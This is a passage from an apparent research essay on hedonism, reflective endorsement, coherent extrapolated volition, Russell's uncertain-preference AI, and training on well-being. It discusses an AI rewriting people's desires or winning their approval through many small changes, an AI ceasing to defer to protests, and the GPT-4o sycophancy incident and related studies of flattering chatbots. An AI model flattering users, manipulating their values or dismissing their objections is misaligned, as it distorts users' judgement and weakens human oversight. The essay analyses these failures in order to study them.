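In *Hedonism Reconsidered*, Crisp (2003) compares two lives. P writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries, and is brave, kind and loving. Q spends her whole life in an experience machine and has exactly the same experiences as P. Hedonism implies that they are equally well off, and Crisp admits that most people will recoil from this. He offers several explanations of why this reaction might be wrong.

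People who aim only at pleasure tend to get less of it. Someone who writes a novel purely for fun, for example, will probably give up in the second chapter. Treating accomplishment as valuable in itself therefore brings more pleasure, even if accomplishment is really valuable only for the pleasure it brings. Rawlette makes a similar point. This could explain very well why people value things other than pleasure in ordinary life, but they wouldn't need the habit if they had an experience machine or an AI that could produce pleasure directly.

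Crisp also suggests an evolutionary explanation. Hunter-gatherers probably rewarded successful members of the group with food and status, so people would have come to prize accomplishment whether or not it was good in itself. Crisp accepts that evolution made people value pleasure too, but thinks that the value of pleasure depends less on other people's opinions, and notes that everyone has always sought it. That isn't much of a difference, since people may all seek pleasure simply because it helped their ancestors to survive.

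His most persuasive example is R, who does everything that P does but enjoys none of it. It is hard to believe that R's life is good for her. This suggests that a good life needs enjoyment, but not that enjoyment is enough. Suppose the value of a life is enjoyment × (1 + achievement). If P has an enjoyment of 10 and an achievement of 1, her life has a value of 20. Q has the same enjoyment but no achievement, so her life has a value of 10. R has the same achievement as P but no enjoyment, so her life has a value of 0. This non-hedonistic formula matches what most people think about all three women.

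Neil Sinhababu argues for hedonism from the reliability of different ways of forming beliefs. In outline, *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* reasons as follows:

1. People can reliably find out what their experiences are like by looking inward. They can tell that a sound they hear has volume, for example.
2. In the same way, they can tell that pleasure is good.
3. Other ways of forming moral beliefs are unreliable, because people have disagreed throughout history even about whether genocide is permissible, and many of them must have been wrong.
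4. Pleasure is therefore probably the only good thing.

The third step is somewhat persuasive. People who feel certain that accomplishment matters should be troubled by how many others have felt certain of terrible things. But the conclusion doesn't follow from it. A jury should ignore an unreliable witness's testimony, not conclude that the opposite is true. The argument would leave people knowing that pleasure is good but unsure whether anything else is.

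The second step is also doubtful. A person can tell by looking inward that a warm bath feels good. It is less clear that they can tell in the same way that there is a reason to produce the feeling, let alone to produce as much of it as possible in other people. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith rejects arguments of this kind, which claim direct access to the goodness of pleasure, and thinks they may be too muddled to state a position at all.

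Still, Sinhababu is right that the case for valuing pleasure is unusually good. Hardly anyone who refuses the experience machine thinks pleasure is worthless. The dispute is over whether an AI could safely ignore everything else, and even someone who thinks hedonism is probably true has a reason to doubt it, because hedonism might be false.

### What people would say if they knew more

What people say they admire, what they choose and what they would approve of on reflection can all differ. A woman might say that a good life includes some sadness, take Hindriks and Douven's pill after a bad week, and later decide that she should have taken it years earlier, or not at all. Krys and colleagues asked people what they admire, while the other studies asked about hypothetical choices.

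The philosopher Basil Smith objected in 2011 that people filling in a questionnaire can't imagine themselves facing a real machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that they may judge better because they are calm. This is plausible, but calm people can still lack information. Weijers, for example, told his participants that they had already tried a machine and enjoyed it, but they had no real experience of one to judge from.

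Mood may also affect the answer. In Weijers's 2018 survey, people who had felt more depressed over the past week were more likely to accept the machine. He tested many possible influences without correcting for their number, so the result may be a fluke. If it is real, it is unclear whose judgement to prefer. Depressed people may be too desperate to choose well, or they may understand better than cheerful people how much pleasure is worth.

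John Stuart Mill proposed comparing pleasures by asking people who have experienced both. Crisp tests this with a story about a soul in heaven who can live either as the composer Joseph Haydn, for 77 years, or as an oyster with mild pleasures, for as long as the soul likes. If Haydn's life contains 10 units of pleasure a year and the oyster's contains 0.1, the oyster's total exceeds Haydn's after 7,700 years. Crisp thinks a hedonist can still favour Haydn, because someone who had experienced both lives might find Haydn's so much more enjoyable that no amount of the oyster's pleasure would make up for losing it.

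The angel then offers to alter the soul's desires so that, even with full knowledge of both lives, it much prefers the oyster's. Crisp says that a hedonist has to accept that the oyster's life would then be better for that soul. An AI able to rewrite brains could change everyone's desires in the same way, and afterwards they would sincerely agree that it had chosen well.

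## Objectives that people would endorse on reflection

When an AI has changed people's desires, their approval shows only that the change worked. Approval from people as they are now is better evidence that an objective is good, and perhaps better still once they have learned the relevant facts and thought about them. Reflective endorsement is the approval a person would still give after doing both.

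Some philosophers and AI researchers want to give an AI the goal of doing what people would endorse on reflection, instead of maximising happiness. The designers would then not have to decide whether pleasure is all that matters. If people would conclude on reflection that it is, the AI would maximise pleasure. Otherwise, it would pursue whatever they would conclude matters. But the designers would still have to say what counts as reflection.

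### The advice of a better-informed self

The American philosopher Peter Railton developed an influential theory of this kind in 1986. He held that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of that person would want them to want. This informed version knows everything relevant about the person's situation, grasps it vividly and reasons without error. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead.

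The advisor has to consider what is best for the real Lonnie. For example, an advisor who knows everything does not need a map, but would still tell a lost traveller to get one.

An AI built on this theory would predict what an informed Ruth would say about a peak state in which every thought hurts. This informed Ruth would know how the state felt and would presumably advise against it, so the AI would discover her objection before altering the real Ruth's brain.

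It is doubtful that anyone could be such an advisor. David Sobel argued in 1994 that comparing two lives requires knowing what each is like from the inside, and that nobody can know this about every life at once. For example, someone who has lived in many places can't also know how it feels to be Amish and to have experienced no other way of life. The advisor could live the lives in turn, but the earlier ones would affect how the later ones felt. If the advisor forgot each life before starting the next and then remembered them all together, there would be no reason to expect a sensible reaction. Sobel also worried that an advisor with so much experience might find the real person's life too limited to be worth living.

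Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that so much information would change the advisor's personality. Ruth might reasonably ask why she should care about the opinion of someone who has lived a thousand lives and no longer resembles her. A defender could reply that people often take advice from those who know more than they do. But Ruth trusts her doctor partly because she can see that the doctor cares about her health, and she can't check what the advisor cares about.

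The peak state shows why Sobel's problem matters in practice. If the imagined Ruth visited it for an uninterrupted hour, then on the simplest change view she would enjoy the rise from 4 to 10, feel nothing while there, and suffer when she fell back to 4. She might conclude that her only mistake was to leave. To learn that the peak is a bad state to live in, she would have to stay long enough for her thoughts to keep hurting her. She would also need a better memory than most people have, because people almost ignore how long a past episode lasted when they judge it.

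### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed an ideal-advisor theory for the whole of humanity, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would work out what people would want under better conditions and act on the result. The calculation has several parts:

- People know more. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so the AI concludes that he would want box B.
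- They think faster, so that they reach conclusions they would never have had time to reach.
- They are more like the people they wish they were. A smoker who wishes she had no craving gets to reflect without it.
- They develop together, arguing with and influencing each other.
- The AI acts where the resulting wishes agree. Yudkowsky wanted it to need more agreement to do something than to hold back.
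- People's wishes about how to do the extrapolation count as well.

Muehlhauser and Helm defend this approach by pointing out that people have desires about their own desires. For example, Mary wants cake but wishes she didn't, and Ryan no longer desires his wife after a brain injury but wishes he did. An AI that gave them what they want now would ignore these wishes. Extrapolating what people would want on reflection would also leave room for moral progress, and it might remove some conflicts between one person's desires and between different people's. If a Christian and a Muslim both learned that their gods did not exist, they would no longer disagree about which god is real.

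They also cite evidence that people understand their own preferences badly. In a 2005 experiment, researchers showed men photographs of two women and asked which face was more attractive. They sometimes used sleight of hand to give the man the photograph he had rejected. Very few men noticed, and the rest were happy to explain their "choice". One said he liked her smile, although he had originally picked a solemn face. This is a good reason not to assume that people accurately report what they want. It is also a reason to worry about reflection, since people who make up explanations for a choice they never made may do the same when they explain their considered values.

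Under this design, the calculation should again include people's objection to the unpleasant peak before the AI has changed anyone. Even if people disagreed about the peak, the AI would be more likely to hold back than to impose it. But the people in the calculation can object only to what they know about. If the designers had confused utility with happiness, the AI might describe the peak to the people in the calculation as the happiest possible state, and they might accept it.

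The AI could avoid that mistake by simulating Ruth at the peak and seeing how she reacts, but a simulation detailed enough to settle the question might itself be able to suffer. Muehlhauser and Helm raise this kind of problem as an open question when they ask whether anyone could run the extrapolation "without doing unacceptable harm". They also ask whose values to include, which extrapolation method to use, and whether the calculation is feasible.

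### An AI that is unsure what people want

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a design that lets an AI act before it has finished working out human values. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he based the design on three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from human behaviour.

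The uncertainty gives the AI a reason to consult people. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that moving Ruth to the peak would be worth +10 to her and a 30% chance that it would be worth −20. It has three options:

- move her without asking: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = +1;
- leave her alone: 0;
- ask her, and move her only if she agrees: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = +7.

The third figure assumes that Ruth knows what is good for her. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues proved the general result in 2017. If U is the unknown value of an action to a person who judges it correctly, then

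E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the value the AI expects if it lets the person decide, and the right side is the value it expects from the better of acting and doing nothing. An AI that is certain of U gains nothing by asking. The gain also shrinks if people make mistakes. If Ruth gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, asking her is worth 7 − 13*e*, which is better than moving her without asking as long as *e* is below about 46%.

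If the AI skipped the question, it could still learn from her reaction. Suppose Ruth cries out when the dog barks, and the AI considers this nine times as likely if the peak is bad for her as if it isn't. The probability that it is bad then rises from 30% to 79%. Keeping her there now has an expected value of about −14, so the AI takes her out.

But this works only if the AI treats the cry as evidence. If it regards crying out as a reflex, equally likely whether or not the peak is good for her, the probability stays at 30%. If it started out certain that the peak was good, no amount of crying would change its estimate. And if the peak leaves Ruth unable or unwilling to protest, the AI may take her silence for consent.

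Yudkowsky also argues that once the AI has learned everything it thinks it can from people, it has no more reason to defer to them. This would be harmless if its conclusions were correct, but if they were wrong, protests wouldn't change its mind because it would already have an explanation for them. Russell's design is still an improvement on an AI with a fixed goal, but its safety depends on whether the possibilities the AI considers include the truth about what people want.

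### Reasonable people might not converge

All three designs assume that reflection has a definite result. *On the limits of idealized values* examines "idealizing subjectivism", the view that a person should value what an idealised version of them would value. It finds the view indeterminate, because there are many ways to idealise someone and they may give different answers. It also finds the view in danger of circularity, because choosing the right way seems to require knowing what matters, which the idealised person was meant to reveal.

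Even with a single method of reflection, people who start out with almost the same values might reach different conclusions. Suppose Ruth gives pleasure 51% of the weight in her decisions and achievement 49%, while her sister gives pleasure 49% and achievement 51%. Both dislike having conflicting values, and each time they notice a conflict, they shift a little weight to whichever value already has more. Ruth ends up caring only about pleasure, and her sister only about achievement. Real reflection is more complicated, but nothing guarantees that it shrinks small differences.

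Carlsmith thinks many people in AI safety rely on convergence without defending it. They expect an AI's values to drift in unpredictable directions as it resolves its contradictions, because contact with the world corrects false beliefs but not unusual values. He points out that the same argument seems to apply to people. He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through familiar territory and then separate. For example, utilitarians and religious believers both approve of giving to charity, but if they took their views to extremes, the utilitarians might favour filling the universe with rats on heroin and the believers might favour spending all their time singing hymns.

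Reflection might also lead people back to hedonism. Carlsmith says various friends of his endorse futures that repeat the best experience forever, or put people in experience machines. Yudkowsky has argued that futures like these would lose almost everything of value. With more thought, some people on either side might change their minds. Even hedonists who agreed on maximising pleasure in the universe could disagree about which pleasure is best.

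Anyone who proposes reflective endorsement as the standard has to accept hedonium if people would endorse it on reflection. Someone who would reject hedonium whatever people concluded is putting another standard above reflection, which isn't necessarily a mistake.

Carlsmith expects that a great many people, given control of the future, would do far better than an AI that wanted only paperclips, and he doesn't conclude that people's values are hopelessly far apart. Convergence also matters less for decisions people can make for themselves. Ruth can stay out of an experience machine without the agreement of a hedonist on the other side of the world, as long as neither of them gets to decide for everyone. The AI would need agreement mainly on things that people can't do separately, such as how to divide resources or what to do with distant galaxies.

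### What ants would want

A superintelligence might also discover options that nobody could understand well enough to have an opinion about. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, explores this in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* through imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants. The humans stand for the AI.

In the first memoir, the humans do only what ants understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters. They never study disease, so they can't help when the ants start dying. In the second, they have more freedom and get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them next to ant colonies. The ants could not have forbidden this, because they have no concept of an anteater farm. In a later memoir, the humans may use what they have learned, but only to take actions that ants would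 recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony, but they can't make an antifungal, and many colonies die.

The last memoir describes something like coherent extrapolated volition. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, since an ant able to understand space travel would be a very different creature. He adds that the Council might give up and maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain. But that would be the humans' idea of what is good for ants rather than the ants' own.

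An AI that consulted people about unfamiliar options could end up maximising happiness in the same way. If it found no fact about what Ruth would want, it might fall back on what it considered good for her. The designers could tell it to leave her alone in such cases, but she would then miss any benefit like the antifungal that it could have offered.

The comparison with ants may exaggerate the gap. People can learn new concepts from each other and from machines, and they can object to something without fully understanding it. A patient who doesn't understand a drug's chemistry can still refuse to take it if it makes her miserable. Conitzer acknowledges that human understanding may have a long way to go, but sees no reason to be confident that it could reach everything that matters. People can probably understand the unpleasant peak, since they can grasp the idea of a life in which thinking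 hurts. They would find it harder to understand states that feel like nothing anyone has experienced.

### Consulting people the AI has already changed

Even people who understand an option may give a misleading answer if the AI has influenced them. Muehlhauser and Helm quote a warning from the philosopher David Chalmers against an AI that ensures "that our values are fulfilled by changing our values". Russell's AI could do this if its goal were to satisfy whatever preferences people have at the time, because some preferences are much easier to satisfy than others.

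Hibbard's rule of judging the future by people's present values would guard against this, but it could also hold people to values they would otherwise outgrow. For example, few adults would want an AI to hold them to what they wanted at age ten.

A more flexible rule would allow changes that people approve of in advance. Ruth might agree to take piano lessons, knowing that they will change her taste in music, but refuse an operation that would make her love the peak. Ryan would presumably welcome treatment that restored his desire for his wife. This fits Muehlhauser and Helm's suggestion that people's desires should be formed by the processes people want to form them.

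The rule has a loophole. An AI could make a hundred small changes to Ruth, asking her permission each time. She might agree to each one, although the original Ruth would have been horrified by the result. To prevent this, the AI would have to get her agreement to the whole series of changes at the start, or keep checking its plans against a record of what she was like before they first interacted. That record would become less useful as she changed for ordinary reasons, and it might be hard to tell those changes from the AI's influence.

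### Chatbots trained on approval

Chatbots already affect people's judgement and then learn from their approval. Developers commonly train them with reinforcement learning on human feedback, in which the model writes responses, people or other models rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. A user's rating is a proxy for whether the response was good, and a model can raise it through sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery).

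In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

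The tests before launch mostly looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it gave the users' response more weight than the testers' concerns. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

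Users' ratings before launch had favoured the new model, but objections came quickly after its release because millions of people could compare it with the old one and complain. It is reassuring that people noticed a bad objective and reversed it, but this depended on OpenAI being able to restore the earlier version.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how flattery affects people's judgement. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but on average the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

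In one of three experiments, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Half got a sycophantic model and half got one that disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, those with the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated their model's responses 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use it again.

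Cheng and colleagues had no neutral comparison group, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. So the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from flattery making people more confident and how much from criticism making them less confident. Nobody knows who was to blame in the participants' own disputes. But the effects were larger in two experiments with invented disputes, where a crowd had already judged the person to be in the wrong. This makes it more likely that the sycophantic answers misled people.

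Participants trusted a reply less when they were told it came from an AI rather than a human, but it changed their judgement just as much. Many people called the sycophantic models "objective" or "fair". The models made people more certain that they were right, and those people then gave the models better ratings. This is a mild version of consulting people whom the AI has already changed.

A rating taken at the end of a chat is a poor measure of reflective endorsement. Asking people again a month later, after they have heard the other side of the story, might be a better one.

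### Two proposals for training on well-being

Two papers argue that developers should aim for more than satisfied users and harmless answers. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written partly by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that AI should support human flourishing. It describes flourishing as a mixture of health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships, which people and cultures will balance differently. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes more narrowly that companies should offer at least one optional mode trained for users' long-term well-being. Users could choose whether the model acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them.

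Two research groups propose measuring what happens to people after a conversation with an AI ends. Anderson and colleagues suggest contacting willing users days or weeks later to ask about regret, clarity and progress towards their goals, and using established questionnaires on life satisfaction and flourishing. Laukkonen and colleagues want long-term studies of mood, loneliness, independence and skill. They would also test how well models reason about moral problems, using methods that accept a range of reasonable answers.

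Long-term results arrive too slowly and too rarely to train a model on every reply, so both papers also propose using early signs of them. Anderson and colleagues would reward replies that help a user see another person's point of view, or train a second model to predict how a conversation will turn out from part of it. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest tracking whether users feel more capable and in control. These measures are better than thumbs-up ratings, but they are still proxies. A chatbot could make people feel capable by telling them they are, and regret can fall because people stop thinking about their choices as well as because they make better ones.

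Both papers warn against giving an AI a single target. Laukkonen and colleagues write that training on one proxy, such as happiness or productivity, may distort the flourishing it is meant to serve, although they also write of "maximizing human flourishing" in their abstract. Anderson and colleagues want separate targets for helpfulness, support, truthfulness and users' control over their own lives, with limits on failures such as manipulation.

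Separate targets help only if the training doesn't combine them into a single score. Suppose a flattering reply scores 10 for support and 2 for honesty, while a frank one scores 6 and 7. If support has a weight of 0.7 and honesty 0.3, the flattering reply gets 7.6 and the frank one 6.3, so the model learns to flatter. If the developers instead reject any reply with an honesty score below 5, only the frank reply remains. This is why the limits in Anderson and colleagues' proposal matter more than the number of targets. The model would still learn to maximise support while staying just above the limit, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how well the test measures honesty.

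Laukkonen and colleagues rely more on sharing the decision among many people. They want communities and users to adapt models to their own values, and many institutions to oversee the process. They describe an earlier project in which about a thousand Americans helped draft principles for one of Anthropic's models. Their approach would avoid applying a single measure to everybody, and a mistake in one community's model need not affect the others. But each model would still learn from some measure of success, and a community could choose a bad one.

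In both proposals, users make the final decision. Anderson and colleagues would let them overrule the model or change its mode at any time, and would have the model briefly explain why it disagrees. If a coach made Ruth miserable, she could turn it off without proving that its measure of well-being was wrong. This protects her well against a weak system that she understands, but it would not protect her from flattery. Participants in Cheng's experiments preferred the model that flattered them, so Ruth might turn off the honest one first.
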